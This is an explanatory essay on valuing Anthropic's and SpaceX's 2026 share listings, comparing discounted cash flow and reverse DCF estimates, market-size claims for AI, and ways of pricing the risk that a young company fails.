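Unlike Anthropic, which sells AI, SpaceX has three businesses with different customers and costs: rocket launches, the satellite internet service Starlink, and AI through xAI. *The $1.8 Trillion Question* (Sathiaseelan, 2026) compares SpaceX's listing value in June 2026 with yearly revenue of roughly $18.7 billion, a multiple of about 95. A single growth rate for the whole company would have hidden which business was supposed to justify that multiple. Damodaran told a separate story about each business and added up the values. His total was about $1.3 trillion, below the offering value of about $1.77 trillion.

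His forecasts for the two older businesses were generous. He assumed that in ten years the launch market would be eight to ten times its present size and SpaceX would hold 60% of it. He expected Starlink, which Multiples.vc reports had $11.4 billion of revenue in 2025, to win customers on aircraft and wherever ordinary broadband is poor, but he thought few people in cities with good broadband would switch to it.

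The AI business had the largest market but the weakest economics. Damodaran allowed for a market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion, not the $26 trillion in the prospectus. He also assumed that xAI's Grok models would become a serious contender for business customers, though he ranked them third or fourth at the time. But he expected growth to require huge investment and gross margins to stay low, because every extra answer uses computing and power, whereas another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. After reading the prospectus, he gave xAI a larger role in the business market and found that the low margins roughly cancelled out the extra revenue.

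SpaceX also rents data centre capacity to Google and Anthropic, and readers asked Damodaran why he had not added this income. He answered that it conflicts with the story he had already valued, because renting computing to its main competitors leaves SpaceX with less to use in competing against them. Renting could be a good business, with higher margins and a smaller market, but an analyst who includes the full value of both plans counts the same data centres twice.

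Damodaran also adjusted the accounts. *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $2.57 billion in 2025. Accountants deduct research and development spending in the year a company pays for it, even if the results will bring in revenue for a decade. Without that deduction, he estimates that SpaceX earned about $4 billion before interest and tax. The change makes the present business look healthier, but if research counts as an investment, the forecast of future investment has to include it, or the valuation will leave out its cost.

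His Anthropic valuation depends on far more revenue for each dollar of value than an earlier SpaceX estimate, made before the prospectus. AllMind's *Is the SpaceX IPO Overpriced?* gives that estimate's inputs as $320 billion of future revenue and an operating margin near 50%, for a value of about $1.22 trillion. Each dollar of eventual revenue is worth $3.80 today in the SpaceX estimate and $1.48 in the Anthropic valuation. The higher SpaceX margin explains more than half of the difference. In June he doubted that AI would ever earn high margins. By October, after seeing Anthropic's accounts, he assumed a margin of 27.5% for the company, still well below the blended margin for SpaceX.

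Other analysts reached quite different valuations from the same prospectus. Morningstar (2026) valued SpaceX at about $780 billion, or $63 a share, against the offer price of $135. It weighted several scenarios by probability and calculated that the offer price was justified only if its "Moonshot" scenario had a 77% chance. Damodaran's $1.3 trillion works out at about $100 a share. If he was right, issuing 555.6 million new shares benefited the existing owners despite diluting their stakes, because each new share sold for about $35 more than it was worth.

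### How fast large companies have grown

All these valuations assume that revenue can be usefully forecast ten years ahead. Going from $50 billion to $1 trillion in a decade takes average growth of 35% a year. Amazon started from almost the same size and grew about 26% a year, from $48 billion of revenue in 2011 to $470 billion in 2021, in one of the best decades any large company has had. If Anthropic matched that growth, its 2036 revenue would be about $490 billion, and the reconstruction would give a value of $0.74 trillion, half Damodaran's figure.

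Amazon is also a flattering comparison because we already know it succeeded. In the interview, Damodaran recalled that neither Amazon's success nor the internet's was obvious in 1999, though people now ask how anyone could have failed to buy the stock then. A fair comparison would include every company that looked promising at $50 billion of revenue, and most of those grew much more slowly than Amazon.

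Two cases, however, make such fast growth more plausible. Tunguz counts 20 years for the software company ServiceNow to reach $10 billion of revenue, 18 for Shopify and 19 for Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic took less than four, which no forecast based on older software firms would have allowed for. Nvidia started from a size similar to Anthropic's in the reconstruction, and AI spending raised its revenue from $61 billion to about $215 billion in two years, or 88% a year. In the reconstruction, Anthropic grows even faster at first, from $50 billion to $240 billion in two years, before its growth slows to 10% by 2036. Nvidia is a near precedent for those first two years, but no company has yet matched the rest of the path, which requires adding $95 billion of sales every year for eight more years.

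*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates what a buyer would earn by paying $2 trillion for Anthropic when its revenue is $60 billion. It assumes that Anthropic has one more year of fast growth and then grows at the best ten-year pace of Google's parent, Alphabet. The buyer's return depends heavily on that one year of fast growth.

| Next year's revenue | Buyer's yearly return over ten years |
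|---|---|
| $82 billion, if the third-quarter slowdown continues | 2.2% to 4.5% |
| $193 billion, at the slowest of eight past growth rates | 11.4% to 13.9% |

A US government bond paid about 5%. At the eventual offer value of $1.5 trillion, the buyer would earn roughly three percentage points more in each row, so even the slow case would roughly match the bond or do somewhat better. But Anthropic's sales history covers only a handful of quarters, and Cape Fear Advisors concludes that it cannot show which year is coming. The reconstruction's first year, at $145 billion, lies between the two.

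Professional forecasts have missed by wide margins over much shorter periods. In January 2026, the investment firm Coatue forecast that Anthropic would have $18 billion of revenue that year, according to slides obtained by Newcomer, a newsletter on technology investing. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in the first nine months. Coatue also expected $200 billion by 2031, compared with $525 billion in the reconstruction. Other investors may turn out to have been too optimistic. In June, the fund manager Gavin Baker said Anthropic would end the year with "well over $100 billion", apparently meaning annualised revenue, according to R&D World. The rate was about $77 billion by September, so it would have to rise by more than 30% in three months to match his forecast.

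If investors with money at stake can be wrong by half within a year, Damodaran's range of $200 billion to $1.5 trillion for 2036 is not too wide. Past growth records still help in choosing the centre of such a range. They suggest that $1 trillion is closer to an optimistic forecast than a neutral one, unless the AI market lets a company keep growing at a size where companies in earlier markets slowed down. Anthropic's first four years are some evidence that it does, but the company was small then and the market was new.

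### When the inputs outweigh the mathematics

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks it is a mistake to value a company like Anthropic with a discounted cash flow (DCF) model. He writes that the calculations can be perfect, but the inputs usually matter far more. He accepts that someone might forecast the cash flows of an old electricity utility, but Anthropic's main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and the technological lead in its industry can change within months. He sees nothing to gain from discounting the cash it might earn in 2045.

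The reconstruction supports him, but for a different reason from the one he jokes about. He suggests that the gap between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably comes from whether one assumes perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. In the reconstruction, that change moves the value by only 6%, while the choice of revenue for 2036, which no formula supplies, moves it by a factor of seven.

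Phalippou's doubts about the business affect the same few inputs. Chip makers, cloud providers and electricity companies may keep much of the money that AI brings in, which would lower Anthropic's margin. Competition could lower both its margin and its market share. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four developers on Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers. With a gap that small, users would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth-placed developer's about 53% of the time. Switching costs might still protect Anthropic, since a business that has built Claude into its software can't replace it quickly. Phalippou accepts this but doubts that it will keep customers for decades.

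Phalippou values Anthropic at "under $1 billion". He says he has no DCF, cost of capital or market share assumption behind the figure, and it is hard to defend if taken literally. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, so its debts and future losses would have to consume nearly all of that for the shares to be worth so little. Phalippou also agrees that the company could one day earn enough to justify $1.4 trillion or more, and a share with a reasonable chance of that outcome is worth more than a few cents. The figure is best read as a provocation and a refusal to join the other forecasters.

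Phalippou calculates that a company worth $1.4 trillion at 25 times yearly earnings needs $56 billion of profit, which takes $280 billion of revenue at a 20% net margin. This understates what a buyer needs because it leaves out the wait, which the calculation he dismisses would include. If the profits take ten years to arrive and buyers require a return of 9.74% a year, the company will have to be worth $3.5 trillion by then. With the same multiple and margin, that takes about $710 billion of revenue.

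Damodaran anticipated this kind of objection in the interview. He conceded that his SpaceX valuation contained a lot of assumptions, but asked, "What choice do you have?" He compares a young company's accounts to a kindergartner's report card, which is a poor guide to how the child will do at college. Parents who save for college still have to choose an amount. Similarly, anyone who pays $83 for an Anthropic share expects the company to earn enough to repay them, or expects a later buyer to believe that it will, and writing that forecast down makes it easier to check.

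Phalippou prefers the way private equity funds value companies. A fund draws up a business plan, chooses how long to hold the company, and works out the most it can pay and still reach its target return. One advantage is that the fund can compare the plan with actual results after a few years. But the fund must also forecast its sale price. For a company like Anthropic, that price will depend on what the next buyer expects of the 2030s and 2040s, so the valuation still depends on a long forecast even if the holding period is short.

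The reply is weaker against an investor who stays away, because that investor does not need to value Anthropic, only to judge that nobody can estimate its value well enough to risk money on it. That seems to be Phalippou's real position, and it is reasonable for someone free to invest elsewhere. But it does not help people who must name a price, such as the company, its banks, or an employee deciding whether to sell.

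For them, Damodaran recommends replacing the single estimate with a range. He turns the most important inputs into probability distributions, and the calculation produces a distribution of values that shows how wrong the central figure could be. A crude version uses only the three revenue cases. With a 25% chance of the low case, 50% of the central one and 25% of the high one, Anthropic is worth $1.37 trillion. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, it is worth $0.97 trillion. Both sets of odds are invented, and Phalippou asks what evidence could ever support real ones. Growth records and Anthropic's results over the next few quarters can narrow them a little. The two guesses give values $400 billion apart, and a buyer at the offer price has to believe odds closer to the first set.

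## Working backwards from the price: what buyers must believe

Anyone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share was betting that the company would be very successful, but few buyers will have worked out how much it must sell to justify that price. A reverse discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis starts from the price and calculates the future revenue and profit that would make it fair. The analyst no longer has to forecast revenue, the hardest input, but still has to judge the profit margin, the cost of capital and how long the company will take to reach that revenue.

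The simplified model of Anthropic in the previous section can also be used backwards, to go from a price to the revenue needed to justify it. The model gave a value of $1.48 trillion for 2036 revenue of $1 trillion, and about $146 billion more for each extra $100 billion of revenue.

| Price | Operating margin in 2036 | Revenue needed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (the offer value) | 27.5% | $1.0 trillion |
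| $1.5 trillion | 20% | $1.5 trillion |
| $2 trillion (the price under discussion in October) | 27.5% | $1.4 trillion |

### Checking a published estimate

Most published versions use a shorter formula. They skip the years in between and value the company in the final year as a multiple of the cash it then produces:

Revenue needed = price × (1 + r)ⁿ / (cash margin × multiple)

The top of the fraction is what the company must be worth in n years for buyers to earn their required return r. The bottom is what the company will be worth per dollar of revenue by then.

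In Webull's *Anthropic's $2 Trillion Valuation Faces a Reality Check*, Chan Ahn, who runs the private equity firm Tessera PE, works backwards from a $2 trillion valuation. He calculates that Anthropic would need about $725 billion of revenue in 2036 if investors require a 10% annual return, or about $950 billion if they require 13%. He assumes that Anthropic will keep 25% of its revenue as cash and that the company will then be worth 25 times that cash.

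| | 10% return | 13% return |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | $725 billion | $950 billion |
| Cash flow at 25% of revenue | $181 billion | $238 billion |
| Value in 2036 at 25 times cash flow | $4.53 trillion | $5.94 trillion |
| Divide by, for ten years' delay | 2.59 | 3.39 |
| Value today | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

Both versions fall $250 billion short of $2 trillion. The cash Anthropic earns in 2036 adds about $70 billion in today's money, and the $131 billion it held before the listing could cover more of the gap. The last $50 billion would have to come from money raised in the listing or cash earned before 2036. Ahn's figures therefore work if Anthropic can avoid using up its savings over the next nine years. If buyers count on none of this money, the revenue needed rises to $830 billion at 10% and $1.09 trillion at 13%.

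The multiple of 25 also assumes a rate of growth. If investors require a 10% return, the terminal value formula gives a multiple of 25 only if cash flow grows 5.8% a year forever, which is faster than the economy is likely to grow. If they require 13%, it would have to grow 8.7% a year. The multiple makes more sense if investors in 2036 see Anthropic as a safe, mature company and require only 8%, because cash flow would then have to grow just under 4% a year. A multiple of 16, which fits a 10% return and 3.5% growth, would raise the $830 billion to $1.3 trillion.

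Ahn worries most about the margin. Anthropic has to grow enormously and become much more profitable while it keeps spending on computing and competing on price. "Underwriting both at once is the leap being asked of public investors," he says. The formula multiplies revenue by margin, so a company that achieves half the expected margin needs twice the revenue.

### Why the answers differ fivefold

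In October the stock research firm New Constructs ran a reverse DCF from the same $2 trillion and found that Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the calculation has revenue growing 1,000% in 2026, doubling in 2027, and then growing 56% a year until 2035, with Anthropic keeping 10% of it as operating profit after tax from the start. Its 2035 revenue would be about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle.

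Damodaran did the same exercise in August. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* he found that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

| Estimate for a price of $2 trillion | Yearly return required | Margin | Revenue needed | Profit or cash flow needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn, 2036 | 10% | 25% | $725 billion | $181 billion |
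| Damodaran, after ten years | 10% | 30% | $1.2 trillion | $360 billion |
| New Constructs, 2035 | 9.33% | 10% | $3.6 trillion | $358 billion |

Damodaran and New Constructs agree almost exactly about the profit. Their revenue figures differ because he assumes Anthropic will earn the margin of a premium seller, while the firm assumes a third of that. The firm's 10% margin after tax is high for 2027, since Anthropic's operating profit was only about 8% of revenue before tax in the second quarter of 2026 and it made a small operating loss in the third. The same margin is low for 2035 if Anthropic's products remain better than those of its competitors. Ahn needs only half as much profit as the other two because he uses a multiple of 25. In *A value investor’s framework for AI*, the Australian fund manager Montgomery Investment Management calculates that Damodaran's figures imply a multiple of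 about 14.5.

New Constructs' low estimate attracted more attention. It put Anthropic's shares at $144 billion, 93% below $2 trillion. In this case, growth slows to 20% a year from 2028 and the margin rises to 20% over ten years. Anthropic would then make $89 billion after tax in 2035, about what Meta makes now. A company with Meta's profits would normally be worth far more than $144 billion, even if those profits were nine years away. The estimate is low mainly because New Constructs deducts $518 billion for computing that Anthropic plans to buy (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility*). Before that deduction, the firm values the business at $662 billion.

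The deduction is right only if the forecast margin leaves out the cost of that computing. If the 20% is what remains after Anthropic has paid its suppliers, New Constructs has counted the cost of the same data centres twice. Without the deduction, the low case would still put the shares about two-thirds below $2 trillion. The deduction also raises the revenue needed to justify the full price, because the business has to be worth $2.5 trillion for the shares to be worth $2 trillion. New Constructs says its assumptions may be too generous, since Anthropic may need more computing than it has planned for. The firm also gave the office company WeWork its "most ridiculous" label before WeWork's failed 2019 listing and later bankruptcy, but one good call is little evidence of its accuracy.

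The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, look only five years ahead and find that Anthropic needs $519 billion of revenue in 2031 to justify its price. They assume a 10% yearly return, a net margin of 23.7%, and a final value of 21.3 times earnings, the multiple at which large American technology companies trade. At a price of $2 trillion, those inputs give a required revenue of about $640 billion. The published figure fits a price of about $1.6 trillion, within the range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion they mention at the start. The $640 billion figure would strengthen their argument that the price is too high, and readers can find the discrepancy because Bernstein and Cummings published their inputs.

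### What $965 billion required

In June, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation private investors had just given it. PitchBook assumed a 12% cost of equity, which is the return shareholders require, and 3% growth after 2030. Those inputs give a value of about $870 billion to $980 billion today, so the price is near the top of the range. If 30% to 35% of revenue became free cash flow, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue that year.

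PitchBook's analyst thought the price depended most on the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service.

| Case | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Anthropic had not yet published its accounts, so the analyst estimated its gross margin by subtracting all computing costs from revenue. This put the margin for the first nine months of 2026 at about 43%, in the middle of the base case. The accounts would show a much higher margin, because they separate the computing costs of serving customers from those of training new models. An investor who compared that figure with PitchBook's thresholds would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had already reached the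 bull case.

Revenue is harder to confirm. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reports that the company projects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. From there, sales would have to grow between 33% and 52% a year to reach PitchBook's range in 2030. At the offer value of $1.5 trillion, the same method requires revenue of $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030, or growth of 66% to 89% a year after 2028. These figures overstate the task because the method assumes that growth falls to 3% immediately after 2030, and a company growing that fast would probably take years to slow down. If some of the growth comes later, less revenue in 2030 can justify the same price.

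### Possible, plausible and probable

Once an analyst knows the revenue a price requires, the next question is whether the company can reach it. Damodaran proposes three tests in *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of slides from late 2025. The required revenue is possible if the market could be large enough to provide it, plausible if a coherent business plan could lead to it, and probable if that plan is one of the most likely outcomes.

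His main example is Nvidia, then worth about $5 trillion. For a company that has finished its fast growth, he uses this relation:

Price = revenue × net margin × (1 + g) × (1 − g / ROE) / (r − g)

Return on equity (ROE) is the yearly profit on each dollar shareholders have invested. A company that earns 64% on new investment and wants to grow 4% a year must reinvest about 6% of its profit, and the term 1 − g / ROE deducts that money from what shareholders receive. With Nvidia's net margin of 53% and a required return of 9%, the revenue needed is $483 billion.

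The longer a company takes to reach the revenue that justifies its price, the more revenue it needs. Suppose Nvidia takes five years and pays its shareholders 2% of its value each year. They still need another 7% a year from a rising share price, so after five years the company must be worth 40% more, and the revenue needed rises to $678 billion. A young AI company that pays its shareholders nothing must justify a price that rises by the full required return every year. This is why Damodaran's figure for Anthropic rises from $1.2 trillion to nearly $2 trillion when the wait lengthens from ten years to fifteen.

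When Nvidia's value had slipped to $4.3 trillion, he estimated that the company would need about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26% a year. He judged this possible and plausible, given the growth in AI chips and Nvidia's dominance, but doubted that it was probable, because competition would reduce both growth and margins. Tesla, at its net margin of about 5%, would need more than $2.2 trillion of revenue, which he thought close to impossible even with robots and self-driving cars. If those new businesses earned much higher margins, the required revenue would fall into the plausible range, so whether a company passes can depend on a margin that nobody has observed yet.

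To justify its offer value, Anthropic needs about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036 with a 27.5% margin. That is possible if the world spends $5 trillion a year on AI, but not if it spends less than $1 trillion. Anthropic could plausibly reach that revenue if businesses that now use Claude for programming also gave it much of their other office work. Given how earlier companies have grown, it is hard to call this the most likely outcome, although Damodaran's own valuation assumes nearly as much revenue. New Constructs' figure of $3.6 trillion is harder to believe, because one company would be collecting about 3% of the world's present economic output.

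### The big market delusion

A company can pass these tests on its own even if the group of competitors it belongs to fails them. Damodaran calls this the "big market delusion," in which investors price each of several competitors as a likely winner, and the revenues they expect add up to more than the market can provide. In *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, he traces the mistake to overconfidence. Large new markets attract unusually confident founders and investors, who play down the competitors pursuing the same customers.

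He gives internet shops in 1999 as an early example. Online sales were 0.5% of American retail, but 289 internet companies went public that year, and their shares rose 90% on average on the first day. Investors correctly expected online shopping to become enormous, but most lost money when the shares collapsed, because the market could not support so many successful companies. He found similar patterns in online advertising in 2015 and cannabis in 2018.

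Damodaran applied the test to AI in August 2026. He put the combined price of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low because venture investors had also priced hundreds of smaller firms. To justify $5 trillion at a blended operating margin of 20%, these companies would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. The ten-year figure is about a dollar of yearly revenue for every dollar of price, compared with 60 cents at the 30% margin he assumed for Anthropic. The table applies both ratios to Anthropic's rumoured price, OpenAI's price in its last funding round before August and PitchBook's figure for xAI.

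| Company | Price in mid-2026 | Revenue needed at a 30% margin | Revenue needed at a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.85 trillion |
| xAI | $0.25 trillion | $0.15 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| All others | $1.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Total | $5.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $5.0 trillion |

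The revenue that OpenAI or xAI would need is modest beside a market of several trillion dollars, but the total for all the companies is twelve to twenty times what customers now spend on AI. That total would also nearly fill the $5 trillion to $6 trillion market that Damodaran was willing to assume when he valued SpaceX, leaving little room for companies that do not exist yet. If the AI market turns out to be $2 trillion a year, these companies cannot all earn what their buyers expect, even at the higher margin.

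The sum slightly overstates the problem because some revenue is counted twice. If a programmer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays $60 of that to Anthropic, the two companies report $160 of revenue from $100 of customer spending. Adding chip makers to the list would make the double counting far worse, since Anthropic's customers ultimately pay for Nvidia's chips.

Uncertainty about which company will win does not justify prices that together imply more revenue than the whole market will produce. Suppose AI revenue will be $1 trillion and one of two equally good developers will get all of it. Careful investors would price each company on an expected $500 billion, and the two figures would add up to the true market. If the buyers of each company were 90% sure it would win, they would price in $900 billion for each, or $1.8 trillion in total. This can happen without anyone holding contradictory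 beliefs, because different people may own the two companies.

A Chinese analysis, *从故事到估值* (2026), avoids the double counting by treating the large cloud companies and model developers as one business, with AI operations priced at $5.5 trillion. In its model, the business builds data centres, waits for demand while replacing worn-out chips, and then sees revenue jump. If revenue reaches about 3% of world output, similar to electricity, and profit margins match those of software, the business is worth about twice its present price. With the same revenue but a utility's profit margins, it could be worth nothing. The current price is roughly what an investor would pay for an even chance of either outcome.

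In the same model, each year of delay in demand removes $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion of value. If chips and other computing equipment last a little over three years instead of four, the model's neutral case loses about 70% of its value. An analyst who checks only the size of the market would miss both risks.

### Markets of $26 trillion and $30 trillion

Companies selling shares can answer the adding-up problem by claiming a market large enough for every competitor. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic planned to tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. In the interview with excessreturnspod, Damodaran said the $26 trillion that SpaceX's prospectus gives for AI was the largest such figure he had seen. His August slides include the bankers' $22 trillion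 estimate for xAI, which he dismissed as "more hallucination than estimate".

Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate is about a quarter of world output and nearly as much as the American economy produces in a year. It reportedly includes all the work that AI models could do, so a lawyer's salary counts as possible revenue for a company whose model can draft contracts. The two companies' markets largely overlap, so adding them together would count much of the same revenue twice.

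Counting wages is reasonable up to a point. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) argues that the $1 trillion software market is the wrong comparison for AI. A hospital that uses Claude to process insurance claims, for example, compares Claude's price with the cost of the staff who would otherwise do the work. The article cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in productivity. But customers would have no reason to buy AI if all of that gain went to the seller. If AI companies kept a third of it, their revenue would be about $0.9 trillion to $1.5 trillion, well short of the $3 trillion or $5 trillion that their combined prices required.

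Damodaran's own estimate also starts from costs. As Montgomery summarises it, listed companies worldwide spent about $65 trillion on operations in 2025, but that total includes materials such as rubber and wheat, which AI cannot replace. American employees earned about $13 trillion, roughly half of it in high-income knowledge work. If AI could do a fifth of that knowledge work, and its sellers could charge a quarter of the wages saved, their American revenue would be $325 billion. If both fractions were a half, it would be $1.6 trillion. Damodaran's worldwide estimates range from under $1 trillion, if AI remains a productivity tool in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it replaces workers broadly.

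The price per task is the weakest assumption in a market-size estimate based on wages. If several developers' AI systems can do a lawyer's work equally well, competition will push the price towards the cost of the computing, however much the lawyer earned. AI could then replace labour worth trillions while the companies selling the AI earn ordinary profits on much smaller sales.

Very large markets also make ambitious targets look small. Anthropic would need only about 3% of a $30 trillion market to reach $1 trillion of revenue. Uber made a similar argument in 2019, claiming a $6 trillion market by counting every trip by private car and public transport in the world. Five years later its revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that market. Alex Brunicki, a venture investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that professionals treat such figures as a kind of mission statement and build their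 own cash flow forecasts, while small investors are more likely to take the market figures literally.

### From required revenue to odds

A reverse DCF shows what results would justify a price, but not how likely they are. Buyers do not have to think $1 trillion of revenue is the most likely result, because a small chance of a much larger success can support the same price. So instead of solving for revenue, an analyst can fix the possible outcomes and solve for the odds that would justify the price. In the simplified model, Anthropic is worth $0.31 trillion with $200 billion of 2036 revenue and $2.21 trillion with $1.5 trillion. If those were the only two outcomes, a buyer at the $1.5 trillion offer value would have to believe the better one had at least a 63% chance. Morningstar's 77% for its "Moonshot" scenario at SpaceX is likewise the probability needed to justify a price. Judging whether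 the real chances are that high takes evidence about customers, costs and competitors.

Damodaran insists that a demanding price is not necessarily too high. In late 2025 he thought investors were overreaching when they valued the developers of large language models at $1.5 trillion or more in total, on combined revenue of less than $100 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic alone sold seven times as much as in the whole of 2025. That growth made the revenue required to justify the 2025 prices much easier to believe in, but it does not prove him wrong, because those prices also depended on profits that are still years away.

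He advises investors to check results against the required path and to change their minds when the two diverge. In the simplified model, a price of about $1.5 trillion requires revenue of $145 billion in 2027 and $240 billion in 2028. In the summer, Anthropic projected at least $40 billion less for 2028. Anthropic could still justify the price by growing faster in the 2030s or earning a higher margin, but the buyer would be relying even more on the years that are hardest to forecast.

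## How the shares can become worthless, and how to price that risk

A forecast of revenue and margins usually describes a company that survives. Many young companies fail, and their ordinary shareholders then tend to lose everything. Suppose an AI company's shares are worth $5 billion today if its plan works and nothing if it fails. A buyer who thinks the plan has a 50% chance of working should pay no more than $2.5 billion, even if the forecast behind the $5 billion is good.

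### Putting zero into the valuation

Damodaran's textbook chapter *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* gives the general formula, in which p is the chance that the company survives:

Value = p × value if it survives + (1 − p) × value if it fails

The value if it fails is whatever a forced sale would bring in. For ordinary shares that is often zero, because lenders and suppliers come first. The formula can then run backwards, from a price to the chance of success that would justify it:

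Break-even chance = price / value if the company succeeds

The company above needs a 40% chance of success to justify a price of $2 billion. If shareholders would still get $500 million after a failure, the analyst subtracts that sum from both the price and the company's value if it succeeds, and the break-even chance falls to 33%.

The company's value if it succeeds has to be in today's money. At a 10% required return, $5 billion today is equivalent to $13 billion in ten years. Dividing the $2 billion price by $13 billion gives a break-even chance of success of only 15%, when the correct figure is 40% ($2 billion divided by $5 billion).

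Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $97 on their first day, which raised the company's fully diluted value from $1.5 trillion to about $1.75 trillion. The table uses two values for success from the simplified model of Anthropic and assumes that the shares are worth nothing if the company fails.

| If Anthropic succeeds | Value today | Break-even chance at $83 | Break-even chance at $97 |
|---|---|---|---|
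| Revenue of $1 trillion in 2036 | $1.48 trillion | 101% | 118% |
| Revenue of $1.5 trillion in 2036 | $2.21 trillion | 68% | 79% |

A figure above 100% means the price is too high even if success is certain. Buyers at $97 therefore need revenue above $1 trillion to be likely.

Most companies have more than two possible futures. The textbook chapter *Valuing Start-Up Businesses* recommends calculating a separate DCF value for each one, which it calls a conditional value, and weighting those values by probability to get an average. Earlier, three revenue cases for Anthropic, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, gave an average of $1.37 trillion. Adding a 10% chance of zero, and reducing the other probabilities proportionally, lowers this to $1.23 trillion. When failure leaves nothing, each percentage point of failure probability removes 1% of the value calculated without that risk.

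*Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* allows an analyst either to forecast average growth across all outcomes, including the bad ones, or to forecast growth only for the outcomes in which the company survives and then multiply the resulting value by p, the probability of survival. An analyst who multiplies by p must leave failure out of the growth forecast, because lowering the forecast for the risk of collapse would count that risk twice.

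### Failure in the discount rate

Many investors allow for failure by raising the discount rate. Suppose a company will pay $1,000 in ten years if it still exists, investors require a 10% yearly return, and the company has a 10% chance of failing each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The expected payment is $349, which is worth $134 today. A single higher rate R gives the same answer:

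1 + R = (1 + r) / (1 − q)

Here r is the required return and q is the yearly chance of failure. If both are 10%, 1.10 / 0.90 is 1.222, so R is about 22%. Discounting the full $1,000 at that rate gives $134 again. An analyst who uses the 22% rate and also multiplies by the 35% chance of survival gets $47, about a third of the correct value. Pazos (2019), in *Valuation Method of Equity-based Security Token Offerings (STO) for Start-Up Companies*, rules out combining the two methods for this reason.

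| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting ten years | Discount rate that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 12% |
| 5% | 60% | 16% |
| 10% | 35% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% |
| 30% | 3% | 57% |

Venture capital firms, which invest in young private companies, aim for returns near the bottom of this table. Damodaran, in *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-Up Firms*, gives typical targets of 50% to 70% a year for start-ups and 25% to 35% for companies about to list. By the formula, a target of 50% allows for a 27% chance of failure every year, and 70% allows for 35%. Pazos calculated that American business survival records would justify a target of at most 27% to 32%, assuming that a failed company leaves investors nothing. The rest of the target may compensate for optimistic business plans or for shares that are hard to sell. Damodaran complains that the targets do not show how much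 of the return is for failure, so an analyst who borrows one cannot tell whether adding a separate failure probability would count the same risk twice.

In his lecture slides, Damodaran advises analysts to keep the risk of failure out of the discount rate. One good reason is that this risk usually fades over time, while a higher discount rate applies forever. In the simplified model, a 2% yearly chance of failure with no end date has the same effect as raising Anthropic's cost of capital from 9.74% to 12%, which lowers its value from $1.48 trillion to $0.93 trillion. If the 2% chance applies only until 2036, the value is $1.21 trillion. The $280 billion difference comes from counting possible failures after 2036, when a successful Anthropic would be a mature company.

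Survival records also show that businesses become less likely to close as they age. Among American businesses founded in 1998, about 19% closed in the first year. Of those that reached their seventh year, under 10% closed during it.

### One company or the whole sector

A developer can fail because a rival beats it, or because customers decide that AI in general is not worth what it costs. The difference matters to anyone who owns shares in several AI companies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole sector fails and every developer fails with it. If the sector succeeds, each developer has a 50% chance of surviving. Overall, each developer has a 40% chance of surviving and a 60% chance of becoming worthless.

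| Developers owned | Chance of losing everything if failures were unrelated | Chance with the shared sector risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20.1% |

Holding ten companies nearly eliminates the risk of having picked only losers, but the 20% sector risk remains no matter how many the investor buys. Diversification also doesn't change the average result, because each investment still has the same 40% chance of success, so it can't make up for overpaying for the shares.

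Investors also require a higher return for bearing sector risk, because they cannot diversify it away and the loss would come when their other savings were falling too. A valuation can include both this premium and a probability of failure without double counting, because the probability lowers the expected cash and the premium compensates investors for the bad timing of the loss. The risk that one developer fails and its customers move to another belongs only in the probability.

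One company's trouble can spread to others. PitchBook (2026) expected bad news in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus to lower the price of both, because investors would use one company's margins to judge the other. In slides on the 2020 pandemic, Damodaran points out that frightened investors can stop funding young companies in a crisis, good and bad alike. Firms that rent out computing power are exposed too, because a developer that fails stops paying them. These links make several failures at once more likely than one would estimate from each company's record alone.

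### How often young companies fail

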